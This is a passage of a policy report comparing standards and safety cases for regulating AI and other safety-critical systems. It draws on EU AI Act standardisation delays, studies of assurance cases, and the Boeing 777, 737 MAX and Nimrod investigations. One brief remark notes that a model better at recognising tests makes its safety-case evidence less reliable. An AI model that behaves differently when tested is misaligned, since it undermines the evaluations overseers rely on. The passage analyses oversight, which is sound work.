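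The AI Act has the same rule for biometrics, so a late standard can lead to more independent checking there. In the other seven areas of Annex III, companies check themselves, and a late standard only leaves them without agreed criteria for doing so.

Standards have come faster under the Cyber Resilience Act, a newer law on the security of products with digital parts. The first was published on 18 November 2026, about 21 months after the Commission requested standards in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The equivalent wait for AI was 38 months. Software security is an older field with more established practice, which fits Smith's explanation for the slow progress on AI. But more than 30 standards are planned under the Cyber Resilience Act, and the first sets out only general principles. Detailed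 standards for products such as routers and password managers are still to come.

Work on standards can continue for years after a law takes effect, as it has for medical devices. The EU adopted its current medical device law in 2017, and the Commission started its list of harmonised standards under that law in 2021. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/193* (2026) was still changing the list in January 2026, for subjects as basic as clinical investigation and the biological evaluation of devices. Some changes are routine, because standards bodies revise old standards. However, Smith says that delays in harmonisation led the sector to rely on "state-of-the-art" standards, which experts accept as current good practice even though the Commission has not cited them.

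Standards can be delayed even when the technology isn't new. Smith mentions that the revision of a European cement standard has taken more than a decade. Builders can keep using an old cement standard because cement behaves much as it did ten years ago. The same delay would do far more damage in AI, because AI systems change while the committee is still discussing them.

### Do standards for procedures last longer?

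A standard can specify how a company should work or how its product should perform in a test. Rules about procedures, such as those in EN 18286, can remain sensible whether the system is a simple statistical program or an agent that works alone for hours. But a standard that listed six ways to attack an image classifier might be out of date as soon as somebody invented a new one.

Aviation offers some evidence that standards for the development process can stay in use while technology changes. Most of the objectives in DO-178B, the main guideline for airliner software, concern how the software is developed. It was published in 1992 and not replaced until DO-178C appeared in 2011, although computers changed enormously in that time. Tests of AI capability go out of date much faster. Once the best models get nearly every question right, the test is no longer useful for comparing them, and by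 then developers may have trained their models on the questions.

Procedural standards may also be easier to agree on, because a committee can require a company to choose an accuracy threshold and record its reasons without agreeing on the threshold itself. The first standards completed under the AI Act (EN 18286) and the Cyber Resilience Act both concentrate on how companies organise their work. This order could partly be planned, since general standards often provide the framework for detailed ones.

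Even so, a procedure can go out of date if it relies on an old way of working. Requiring a new assessment for each version relies on a system having distinct versions, but Nannini and colleagues observed that an agent's behaviour can change while it is running. Similarly, a rule that an engineer must review every change relies on people being able to read changes as fast as the developers' tools produce them.

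A procedural standard lasts partly because it contains few claims about the product, which is its larger drawback. The layered standards that Bisconti and Galisai propose could help if a small group updated the test layer every few months. But the Commission would need a quick way to review each update, because a three-month review would use up most of the time saved.

### Safety cases and the pace of releases

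A safety case covers a particular model, so it can be up to date when its author finishes it. But if writing and reviewing the case takes longer than the gap between releases, the company has to either delay the next model or release it without a finished case.

The time between major releases can be short. In 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November, which is an average of about three months apart. The number of releases that go by during a review can be estimated in the same way as the doublings:

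releases during the review = review time ÷ time between releases

British regulators of older industries work on much longer timescales than AI developers. The Office for Nuclear Regulation began assessing the UK HPR1000, a Chinese reactor design, in January 2017 and finished in February 2022. At one release every three months, an AI developer would release about 20 models in that time. Offshore operators must normally submit a safety case at least six months before a platform starts production, enough time for two AI releases. Reactors and platforms stay in use for decades, so even a long review is short compared with their working lives, but six months could be most of the time that an AI model is its company's best product.

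AI developers would therefore need a much faster process. They could start writing the safety case during development, as Buhl and colleagues recommend, so that only the last test results are missing when training ends. They could also reuse parts of the previous case. If a full review takes 12 weeks and a new model changes a third of the argument, reviewers could check only the changes in about four weeks, well within a three-month release cycle.

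This only works if the rest of the argument is unaffected. If the new model is better at recognising tests, every test result in the case becomes less reliable, including those in sections that nobody rewrote. An inability argument can also stop holding all at once, and the company then has to write a different kind of argument, perhaps without a template. A schedule based on small changes would fail at the release that most needs careful review.

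Delays also have different effects under the two methods. When the AI standards were late, the EU postponed the duties, and companies could keep selling their products. If a safety case is late and a regulator must approve it, the company has to wait to release its product. The company therefore has a strong reason to finish on time, but also to press reviewers for a quick answer. Where no approval is required, as with the model reports under the EU code of practice, a developer that is running late could check its justification less carefully and release the model on schedule.

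### Ways to shorten the lag

The Commission can already write common specifications when standards are late. However, according to the preamble to the AI Act, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), it should first consider whether the standard's technical complexity caused the delay. The committee gave complexity as one of its main reasons for being late, so the Commission would have to explain why it could do better. It could probably save time where experts disagree about wording or working methods. But if nobody knows which robustness test predicts safe performance, a specification written quickly could give legal protection to providers that rely on a poor test.

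*Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) describes a broader reform, the Commission's proposal to replace the 2012 law that governs European standard-setting. Adach writes for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology and welcomes the proposal. One complaint about the current law is that it has adapted poorly to fast-moving technologies, especially software. The proposal covers common specifications, designated standards organisations, a new Chief Standardisation Officer and rules on transparency and inclusion.

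The reform will probably come too late for the current AI standards. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it, and even the AI Act amendment, which they treated as urgent, took almost eight months from proposal to final text. At that speed, the new law would be ready in about June 2027, six months before the first high-risk duties begin. It could make more difference to later revisions and to any standards for general-purpose models. Its goals also conflict, since wider participation was one of the things that slowed the AI committee.

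The United States has a much shorter timetable, with minimum standards for AI companies' internal controls due on 31 January 2027. Internal controls concern how a company supervises its own work, so these standards will probably resemble EN 18286 more than a test of models. That makes a short deadline more realistic, because the drafters don't have to agree on how to measure accuracy or robustness. A company could meet such standards by giving someone the authority to stop a release, but that person would still need a way to tell whether the model was safe.

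## Comparative studies, experiments and surveys

Few researchers have applied both methods to the same product. Hawkins, Habli and colleagues did so in *Assurance Cases and Prescriptive Software Safety Certification* (2013), using the software that controls an aircraft's wheel brakes. They worked out what an assurance case for the software would contain and what DO-178C, the guideline for airliner software, would require. They then compared the two on clarity, rationale, ease of review, predictability and effort.

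### One braking system, two methods

The assurance case started from dangers to the aircraft, such as losing the brakes on landing. The researchers traced how the software could contribute to each danger, set safety requirements to prevent it, and argued that the software met those requirements at each stage of design. They also had to claim that the design had not introduced new dangers.

Supporting that claim takes a software hazard analysis, in which engineers ask what would happen if, for example, a brake command arrived late or not at all. The researchers found that DO-178C doesn't require one. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, explain that the guideline leaves out safety analysis on the assumption that somebody has already done it for the whole aircraft. Its objectives are meant to show that the software meets its requirements, so they can miss a danger created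 by a design choice. DO-178C does require developers to tell the aircraft's safety engineers about new requirements that arise during design, but a danger that nobody has noticed won't lead to a new requirement.

The assurance case was stronger on rationale, because its author has to explain why each piece of evidence matters. These explanations also help a reviewer see how a test result relates to a brake failure. A list of objectives is easier to check if the reviewer only wants to know whether the developer has done everything required.

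DO-178C was more predictable than an assurance case. A developer can read its objectives before starting and know roughly what the certifier will ask for, whereas a developer writing an assurance case may learn only at review that the argument isn't good enough. Argument templates can narrow this difference. Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues (2011), in *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, tried a set of them in two real-world case studies. They looked at whether the templates were flexible, revealed gaps in the assurance, and kept the argument focused on how software contributes to hazards.

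It is hard to judge from the braking study how much effort each approach takes, because nobody timed two teams doing the work. Writing an argument takes more skill and time than following a list of objectives. But it might let a developer skip activities that do little to reduce risk, although Hawkins and colleagues conceded in 2011 that this doesn't always happen in practice.

The researchers worked from a specification, not an operating aircraft, so they couldn't show which method would prevent more accidents. They also had a stake in the result, because two of them, Kelly and McDermid, did much of the early research on safety cases, as Habli and colleagues recount. Their preference for explicit arguments is therefore unsurprising, and the point they conceded to DO-178C on predictability carries more weight. Their finding that DO-178C lacks a hazard analysis depends least on their judgement,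 because anyone can check the guideline's objectives.

One comparative study concluded that standards conformity and safety cases complement each other. A developer can follow the aircraft software standard DO-178C and add an argument that explains why the resulting evidence shows that a particular system, such as an aircraft's brakes, is safe. Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, also calls a combination sensible. Experts don't agree on which software standards are right, but the standards record experience that someone writing an argument from scratch might ignore.

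### Two kinds of evidence in British nuclear plants

British nuclear regulators already take what engineers call a two-legged approach to computer-based safety systems. The operator has to demonstrate "production excellence", meaning the supplier followed accepted standards, ran a quality assurance programme and tested every function. The operator also needs independent "confidence-building" measures, in which people outside the supplier examine the finished software, the production process and the tests. If assessors find a weakness in production, the operator has to compensate with measures aimed at that weakness.

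Guerra and Sheridan (2014), in *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?*, asked whether following a standard is enough for less critical equipment, which may fail as often as once in every 10 or 100 times it is needed. They concluded that it isn't, even for the production leg, because people often can't justify a link between the techniques in a standard and the product's failure rate. They would also require direct evidence of how the product behaves, such as its accuracy, response time and ability to recover from faults.

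They describe typical situations from their work as consultants. In one, a plant operator wants to use a sensor that has been on the market for many years. The sensor would fail a strict compliance check because its manufacturer has lost some of the development records and used methods that were good practice 20 years ago but no longer meet current standards. Assessors can instead test the sensor, analyse its code and study the faults that users have reported.

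Another sensor may have similar gaps in its records because its manufacturer never worked in an orderly way. If the manufacturer didn't keep track of versions, a good test result might belong to a different version from the one in the plant. Doubts about how the sensor was produced can therefore weaken the evidence about the sensor itself. An assessor who only looked at which documents were missing might treat the two sensors alike.

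Checking the product can also reveal dangers missing from the production records. When an operator replaces an old control unit with an ordinary computer meant to do the same job, the computer may respond more slowly or fail in new ways, and the plant's old documents may not cover the consequences. Guerra and Sheridan analyse how each failure could create a hazard, then look for safeguards in the surrounding system. They use this method even when nobody can see inside the computer's operating system, a problem shared by companies that build on someone else's AI model.

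These examples explain why the two kinds of evidence belong together, but they don't measure the benefit. Guerra and Sheridan worked for Adelard, a consultancy that helped develop safety cases and carries out such assessments. Their examples are based on real projects that they altered and merged for publication, so readers can't tell how often the combination found a fault that one method would have missed, or what the extra work cost.

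### What perfect compliance leaves out

In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) tested three American digital-security standards, which cover federal tax information, card payments and the electric grid. They assumed that an organisation follows every word of a standard and does nothing more. Six researchers with an average of 14 years' experience divided the standards among themselves, and at least three read each one line by line. They looked for instructions that would leave an organisation insecure, and kept an issue only if everyone who had read that standard agreed on it.

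The researchers found 148 issues, including 81 across the tax standard's 309 security controls. They rated two of these 81 as extremely high risk, 13 as high, 32 as moderate and 34 as low. Complying with the tax standard could make an organisation less secure. For example, the standard told technicians how to restore a system from a backup after an attack but not to check the backup first, so they could reinstall the attacker's software. It also required people to change passwords regularly, which encourages them to write passwords down near their desks.

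Four compliance experts then examined 49 of the issues. They confirmed an issue if they had seen it themselves, and called it plausible if they thought it could arise elsewhere.

| Standard | Issues examined | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax information | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Card payments and electric grid | 29 | 19 | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 49 | 36 | 10 | 3 |

The experts confirmed 73% of the issues they saw. That share may not hold for all 148 issues, because the researchers gave priority to the most serious ones. The two experts on the tax standard, who worked for New York City, also rated the problems as less likely to occur than the researchers did, but about as severe. On the other hand, all four experts worked in compliance and might have been reluctant to criticise the standards.

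The New York experts rejected one issue, a worry about the names of taxpayers' relatives, because the city encrypts whole tax records. The standard didn't require that, so another organisation could comply without doing it. New York also had a board that reviewed every requested change to its systems, which dealt with several other gaps. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) later examined how organisations add such measures of their own to make up for what compliance programmes lack.

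The 2020 study has no comparison group. It shows that a fully compliant organisation can have serious weaknesses, but not whether it has more or fewer than one that ignores the standard. The researchers also read each standard by itself, although other rules may fill some gaps. And since the experts judged only issues that the researchers had found, nobody knows how many they missed.

The method would be easy to apply to AI standards. A small team could read a draft the way a company eager to do the minimum would, then ask people who run such systems whether the problems it finds are real. The American experts needed only about 85 minutes each. Getting a standard corrected may be harder. The researchers found no clear process for reporting problems, though their work led to one change in the card-payment standard. Under the AI Act, only a member state or the European Parliament can lodge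 a formal objection, so a researcher would have to persuade one of them to do so.

### Can reviewers find a flawed argument?

A safety case protects people only if someone notices when its argument is bad. Researchers could test this by planting known flaws in a safety case and counting how many the reviewers find. Graydon and Holloway describe experiments of this kind for inspections of computer code. Because the researcher controls which flaws are present, such experiments measure reviewers' skill better than a survey of their opinions would.

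Finding enough suitable reviewers is difficult. Students will volunteer, but they may not review as professionals do, and professionals have little time. Suppose reviewers normally find half of the planted flaws, and a new checklist raises this to 70%. If each person looked for one flaw, an experiment would need about 93 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Planting several flaws in each document would reduce that number, but not proportionally, because one person's successes and failures aren't independent.

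Experiments also have to use short documents, whereas a safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. A reviewer who finds a false assumption in a three-page argument might miss one in a document that long, especially if the evidence against it is in a separate test report.

Real safety cases are long, which is one reason for interest in using language models to write or check them. The US Federal Aviation Administration has suggested that AI could generate certification documents. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) investigated whether there was "any science behind the buzz". An argument written by a model can have the right structure but unsound logic or missing evidence for an important step. A human reviewer may find such an argument harder to criticise than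 an untidy one.

An experiment that tests a language model as a reviewer would have to count false alarms as well as flaws found. If a model raised 200 objections to every safety case, they might include all the real flaws, but people would still have to work out which objections mattered. The test should also use safety cases that the model hasn't seen in training, since published examples often come with published criticism. A model might also overlook its own mistakes if it reviewed an argument it had written.

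Habli and colleagues suggest that safety cases may work partly because writing them makes engineers understand their system better. If so, a company that asked an AI model to write its safety case could get a better document but have engineers who know less about the product. To detect this, a researcher would have to question the engineers or observe what they did differently afterwards, because comparing the quality of the documents wouldn't reveal it.

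### What it means for a method to work

NASA paid for two reviews of assurance cases by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill. The first (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases from a range of fields and surveyed how people evaluate them. According to Habli and colleagues, the second, *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017), identified seven claims that supporters make, including that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, assign responsibility better, and offer an efficient route to certification.

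Few of the publications behind these claims reported systematic studies, and Habli and colleagues find the claims too broad to test easily. One claim, that assurance cases succeed "where suitable", would be hard to disprove because a supporter could always say that a failed project wasn't suitable.

The evidence for standards is no better. Graydon and Holloway organised a workshop in 2014 on how to find out whether software safety standards work. They point out that accepting software because it meets an untested standard is an experiment, since people learn only later whether the product is safe, and may not learn at all if nobody collects the right data.

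Graydon and Holloway find unconvincing the usual argument that aviation's good safety record shows its standards work. Careful developers might both follow standards and produce safe software, without the standards causing the safety. Accidents are too rare to compare reliably, and some certifiers are reportedly more lenient than others. A standard that worked for older aircraft might also work less well for more complex or more autonomous systems.

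People at the workshop didn't even agree on what "working" would mean. Graydon and Holloway group their answers into four:

- The standard limits the uncertainty about whether software is safe or correct.
- It prevents or catches particular mistakes that have caused trouble before.
- It teaches developers good practice, or keeps incompetent ones out of the market.
- It gives certifiers the power to demand a safer design.

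A vague standard does little to limit uncertainty, but an expert certifier could still use it to refuse a dangerous product. That benefit mostly disappears when companies assess themselves, as the AI Act allows in most high-risk areas. A vague AI standard would then have to help mainly by teaching developers. A regulator could check whether this happens by comparing developers' practices before and after they adopt the standard.

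Habli and colleagues would compare competing explanations in a similar way. One explanation might be that writing a safety case leads engineers to change a dangerous design, and another might be that it takes time away from testing. Researchers could follow a few projects and record which design changes came from the safety case and what work the team dropped to write it. They could do this without waiting for an accident, but companies would have to let them watch.

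### What practitioners think

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) is based on interviews with the nine people who agreed to take part, out of 45 invited. They were two software developers, two safety analysts, a research engineer, two assessors from a US certifying agency and two university researchers, with between six and 25 years of experience in fields such as cars, railways, medical devices and aviation. After the interviews, the interviewers asked them to rate the benefits and problems they had mentioned from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important).

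| Benefit of assurance cases | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Helps developers and assessors communicate | 3.86 |
| Gives developers a framework for thinking about safety | 3.86 |
| Fills the gap when a new kind of system has no rules yet | 3.71 |
| Is easy to understand as a diagram | 3.14 |

The ranking of these benefits means little because so few people rated them. The averages are consistent with seven respondents, not nine, and with seven, one person changing a rating by one point would move the average by 0.14, about the difference between 3.86 and 3.71. The interviews are more informative. One analyst said that writing down an argument had exposed assumptions for which there might be no evidence, and an assessor said that the structure made it easier to tell a manufacturer exactly what was wrong.

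Participants considered size the most serious problem, because large safety cases are hard to read and navigate. The second most serious was keeping the case up to date when the software changes, and the third was the shortage of people who can write a convincing argument. All three would matter for an AI developer that releases a new model every few months. Some participants also worried that manufacturers have too much freedom and could leave out an inconvenient hazard. Seven of the nine participants recommended starting the case early in development and updating it often.

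The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts and at software safety events, so people who had given up on assurance cases may be missing from the sample. They also didn't ask participants to rate standards on the same scale. The results show what experienced users like and dislike about assurance cases, but not whether those users would prefer them to a good standard.

### Comparing AI companies' frameworks with standards

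The leading AI companies use safety frameworks to decide whether a model is safe enough, but these frameworks are neither standards nor safety cases. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards for managing risk. The main standards were ISO 31000, which applies to any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts it to AI. The table gives some of the main differences.

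| Task | Risk management standards | Companies' frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | Search widely, and consider the limits of current knowledge | Mostly start from a fixed list, such as weapons and cyberattacks |
| Setting limits | Define how to measure likelihood and consequences | Set capability thresholds, often without explaining the choice |
| Analysing risks | Use several methods, but seldom say which | Rely mainly on model tests; some use early warning signs to trigger deeper ones |
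| Involving outsiders | Consult them, but rarely require outside testing | Vary in when and how far they involve outside experts or testers |
| Reporting incidents | Not covered explicitly in the general standards | Some companies have reporting channels |

The most important gap in the frameworks is that they don't link test results to risk. A framework may require stronger safeguards once a model can help a beginner make a weapon, but give no estimate of how likely an attack then becomes or how many people it might harm. Aviation regulators, by contrast, limit catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. Ziosi and colleagues also couldn't tell whether thresholds at the same level, such as one for biological weapons and one for automated AI research, represent similar amounts of risk.

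Adopting the standards wouldn't close this gap by itself. ISO 31000 calls for estimates of likelihood and consequences but gives no method for making them when a model's abilities are new. Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the standards with the companies' own practices. Future standards would keep the companies' tests and early warning signs but require companies to explain each threshold and the risk that remains after safeguards. Those explanations would make up much of a safety case.

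The study compared documents, so it can't show that a company with a more complete framework releases safer models. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that companies may also do more internally than they publish. The results apply to the 2025 versions of the frameworks, which companies revise often.

### Certifying an emotion-recognition system

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, tried out an assessment on a working AI system that recognises emotions in faces. The system comes from an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. The researchers had previously found several faults in the original software, but its developers no longer maintained it, so the researchers built a close copy that they could repair.

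They assessed the copy with the Fraunhofer AI Assessment Catalogue, a detailed questionnaire from a German research organisation. The assessor collects test results and documents for each question, then uses them to argue that the system meets the criteria. The catalogue therefore combines a standard's fixed list of topics with some of the reasoning found in a safety case.

The first assessment showed that the data contained too little information about race and age to judge whether the system treated different groups fairly, so the researchers switched to data that included it. Technical tests then revealed further problems, including inconsistent performance, that a check of the documents alone could have missed. After repairs, the system was more accurate and met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness.

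The assessment clearly led to changes in the system, which most studies of either method cannot show. But there was only one system, and no second team tried to improve it without the catalogue, so some of the gain might have come from spending more time on an old model. The same researchers rebuilt the system, repaired it and judged the result. They also assessed only two of the catalogue's six areas, reliability and fairness, both of which they had rated as medium risk. For lack of time, they left out other areas with the same rating.

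Even if the system had passed, that would not be enough to sell it in the EU once the high-risk rules apply. Fraunhofer completed the catalogue before legislators finished the AI Act, and the catalogue has no legal status as a standard. Emotion recognition also falls under biometrics, so without harmonised standards or common specifications to apply, a company with the same test results would still need a notified body to assess its system.

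## What accident investigations found

Aviation authorities approved the Boeing 777 and the Boeing 737 MAX largely by checking them against rules and standards, and both later behaved dangerously in flight. The Royal Air Force's Nimrod fleet had a safety case when fire destroyed one of the aircraft in 2006. The fire started when fuel reached a hot pipe, not because of a software failure, so the accident is relevant to AI only for what it shows about written safety arguments and the people who review them.

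### The Boeing 777 and the untested sequence

On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 was climbing away from Perth, Australia, when its displays warned the pilots that it was close to both its minimum and maximum safe speeds. The nose pitched up, the aircraft climbed from about 38,000 to 41,000 feet, and its indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The captain disconnected the autopilot, returned to Perth and landed safely.

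The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the upset to the unit that measures the aircraft's motion. This unit has six accelerometers, more than it needs, so that it can ignore one that fails. ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) gives the sequence:

1. In June 2001, one accelerometer failed in an unusual way. It sent out high readings, whereas most failed accelerometers read zero. The unit stopped using it.
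2. The unit restarted whenever someone switched the aircraft's power off and on. At start-up, its software didn't check the stored record of the failure.
3. During the 2005 flight, a second accelerometer failed. The software excluded it but started using the first one again, and sent the false readings to the flight computer and autopilot.

The software's developers had followed DO-178A, an earlier edition of the guideline for airliner software. Boeing and the unit's manufacturer had tested all the features of its navigation software, but no test combined a high-reading failure, a restart and a second failure. The ATSB explained that certification depended on testing the software against its original requirements, which didn't include this combination. Every version of the software contained the error. Other functions hid its effects in one version, but a 1998 update, made partly to simplify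 repairs, exposed it again.

The investigation supports the usual lesson that testing against a specification can't find what the specification leaves out. The missing test need not have been large. With six accelerometers, there are 30 ways for one to fail and then another. If each can fail high or at zero, there are 120 sequences, or 240 if a restart may or may not happen between the two failures. Engineers could automate that many tests, but someone first has to realise that a restart matters. After the upset, the manufacturer tested its corrected software by making several parts fail and then switching the power off and on.

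A safety case might have required the developer to support the claim that the unit never uses a sensor it has already rejected. A reviewer trying to defeat that claim could have asked about restarts. An engineer doing a software hazard analysis could have asked too, but the aircraft braking study found that DO-178C doesn't require that kind of analysis.

But Boeing's engineers had already considered false readings from this unit, and early in development they gave the flight computer a function to soften their effect. Analysis and testing then wrongly indicated that such readings could not occur, which made the function seem unnecessary. A safety case written at that point might well have repeated the mistake, with evidence to support it. Boeing kept the function anyway, and the ATSB found that the function and a backup sensor unit prevented a more severe upset.

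The pilots also had no checklist for unreliable airspeed readings. Boeing supplied one with its other aircraft types, but not with the 777, because it had designed the unit to prevent the problem. It added one for the 777 in December 2006.

False sensor data caused a more harmful upset on an Airbus A330 in 2008. According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), one of the plane's three motion-sensing units sent incorrect values, and the flight computers responded by pitching the aircraft down, which injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers.

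The 777 case is a possible counterexample to Rushby's statement that investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to faulty software, because the ATSB called the fault a latent software error. The statement could still hold if the error is classed as a gap in the requirements, or if the upset wasn't serious enough to count, but then the good record of software standards depends partly on how one defines "faulty software" and "serious".

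### The 737 MAX and its changes

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017 as a new version of an aircraft dating from 1967. It had new engines and a software function called MCAS, which could push the nose down by adjusting the tail. Two 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). The FAA (2022) later listed safety issues that included MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its ability to repeat its commands, and how far it could move the tail.

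In 2019 the FAA asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities to examine the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. The group, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft must show that the changed parts, and any parts they affect, meet the regulations. It doesn't have to reassess the rest, and it can sometimes use older versions of the regulations. The 737 MAX therefore had to meet a mixture of rules, some from 1967 and some from after Boeing applied for certification in 2012.

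The team concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule and that the rule worked for changes considered separately. But it did not adequately address the combined effect of many changes, interactions between systems, or how pilots would cope. An aircraft could pass on each change even if the changes were dangerous together.

MCAS also changed during certification. Boeing first designed it for tight turns at high speed, then adapted it for flight at low speed, and a relatively mild function became much more aggressive. Boeing didn't consistently update its safety assessments to match, and it never evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the documents it sent to the FAA. The draft operating manual for pilots described MCAS, but the final version left it out. As a result, the FAA board that decides what training pilots need was not fully aware of MCAS.

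Based on FAA guidance, Boeing also assumed that pilots would react immediately to heavy forces on the controls by adjusting the trim or otherwise changing how they were flying. The pilots in the two accidents didn't react that way. The team questioned whether certification adequately accounts for pilots being startled or facing several alarms at once.

The 737 MAX only partly supports the claim that an aircraft can comply with every rule and still be unsafe, though people often cite it as proof. Boeing and the FAA did not apply, or only partly applied, some existing rules and methods on human factors and system integration. The paperwork was so fragmented that the review team struggled to tell whether Boeing had fully demonstrated compliance, and some members wanted the FAA to recheck compliance with three regulations. The team's chair, Christopher Hart, also warned that compliance doesn't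 necessarily ensure safety, because rules can't cover every situation. The Changed Product Rule was a weakness in the approach itself, since people followed it and still missed the danger, but the outdated safety assessments were a failure to carry the approach out properly.

The FAA's oversight also failed. The FAA lets some Boeing employees approve work on its behalf, and it delegated to them a high percentage of the approvals for the 737 MAX. The team considered delegation normal and said that even extensive delegation need not reduce safety if the regulator stays properly involved. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to independently judge Boeing's plans for certifying it, and some FAA engineers had limited experience of key technical aspects of the aircraft. The team also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

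In a safety case for MCAS, Boeing would have had to justify relying on one sensor and on a quick reaction from the pilots. An airline pilot who read those assumptions could have challenged them. The team recommended that manufacturers assess each change as part of the whole aircraft, including its crew, and question their assumptions, which would bring certification closer to a safety case. But Boeing already had to write safety assessments, and some of them went out of date. A safety case could have gone out of date too, and the same FAA office would probably have reviewed it.

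AI providers could run into a similar problem with updates, because the AI Act requires a new assessment only after a substantial modification. A company that updates its patient-ranking software every month could make many changes, none substantial by itself, and end up with a product very different from the one it assessed.

### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet, an early jet airliner. Its manufacturers made three design decisions that brought fuel and heat dangerously close together. They fitted a hot-air duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979, and added permanent equipment for refuelling in flight in about 1989. In 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire after refuelling in mid-air over Afghanistan and was lost. Fuel had probably overflowed and reached the hot ducting, in a part of the aircraft that the crew couldn't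 get to and that had no automatic fire suppression.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of Haddon-Cave's inquiry, treated the safety case as the best chance to find these design flaws before the accident. Military regulations had required safety cases since September 2002. Haddon-Cave later recalled that the Nimrod safety case took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. The table is based on the inquiry's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

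| Organisation | Role | What the inquiry found |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems, a defence manufacturer | Wrote the first two phases | Left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and deliberately hid the scale of this from its customer |
| The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team | Managed the work and wrote the third phase | Gave the project to a relatively junior person, didn't read BAE's reports carefully, and approved them |
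| QinetiQ, a defence technology company | Independent adviser | Sent a poorly briefed person to the key meeting, and signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports |

One of the hazards that BAE left open and unclassified was H73, the risk of a fire caused by the hot-air duct. The Nimrod team later rated it "tolerable". Haddon-Cave wrote that the safety case missed the key dangers, but it did list this one. The people responsible for assessing H73 failed to do so properly. A reviewer who asked about every open hazard would have come across it.

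The inquiry found that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This was confirmation bias. The flying record was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because about 20 of those years came before the aircraft had permanent refuelling equipment, and the air force had used the fleet more heavily since the late 1990s. In November 2004, before the safety case was finished, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. The inquiry said this should have been a wake-up call.

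The aircrew and engineers at the Nimrods' home base were best placed to object to the safety case, but none of them helped write it and very few knew it existed. The Ministry of Defence was also trying to cut costs by 20% in five years. *XV230 Chapter 13*, a chapter of the inquiry's report, mentions that managers weren't monitoring trends in fuel leaks.

Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" if people use them properly, although critics often use Nimrod to argue that they produce paperwork instead of safety. The inquiry's evidence largely supports him, because the independent adviser did not read the reports. That was the most basic part of its job, and it did not require a better theory of argument.

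However, the same problems had appeared elsewhere. According to Haddon-Cave, Lord Cullen's earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash heard that railway companies relied on outside consultants and wrote safety cases mainly to comply with regulations, and that their auditors followed paper trails without checking actual practice. Haddon-Cave also found weaknesses in military safety cases generally. Some gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and some described old aircraft as designed, ignoring wear. Because these mistakes recur across industries, a regulator that uses safety cases has to expect them and plan for them.

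A prescriptive standard might have worked better in this case. If it had banned fuel systems next to very hot ducts, or required fire suppression wherever the two shared a compartment, an inspector could have checked the aircraft against that rule without judging an argument. However, according to an anonymous post in the online forum thread *Nimrod Airworthiness*, the aircraft failed to meet the military's design standard. This is weak evidence, but if it is true, the relevant standard existed and the aircraft kept flying anyway.

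Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them much shorter and writing them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Each type of aircraft would have one case, backed by a single register of risks. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that their writers would focus on managing risk instead of assuming safety from the start. Greenblatt's proposal that AI companies publish risk reports has a similar purpose.

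Writing a safety case in-house makes it easier to use the knowledge of people who work with the system, but those writing it still want the system approved. The Ministry of Defence's own team gave the fatal hazard its "tolerable" rating. AI developers already know their models better than an outside consultant would, so they are more likely to need an independent reviewer with the time and authority to object.

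Haddon-Cave (2013) says in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* that the government accepted almost all of the inquiry's 84 recommendations. However, the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4 Risk assessments and safety cases* (2024) still uses "safety case" rather than the new name. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC*, a manual on safety cases for aircraft, has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on Nimrod. Better guidance should help, but it isn't evidence that reviewers now read safety cases more carefully.

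### What accidents cannot show

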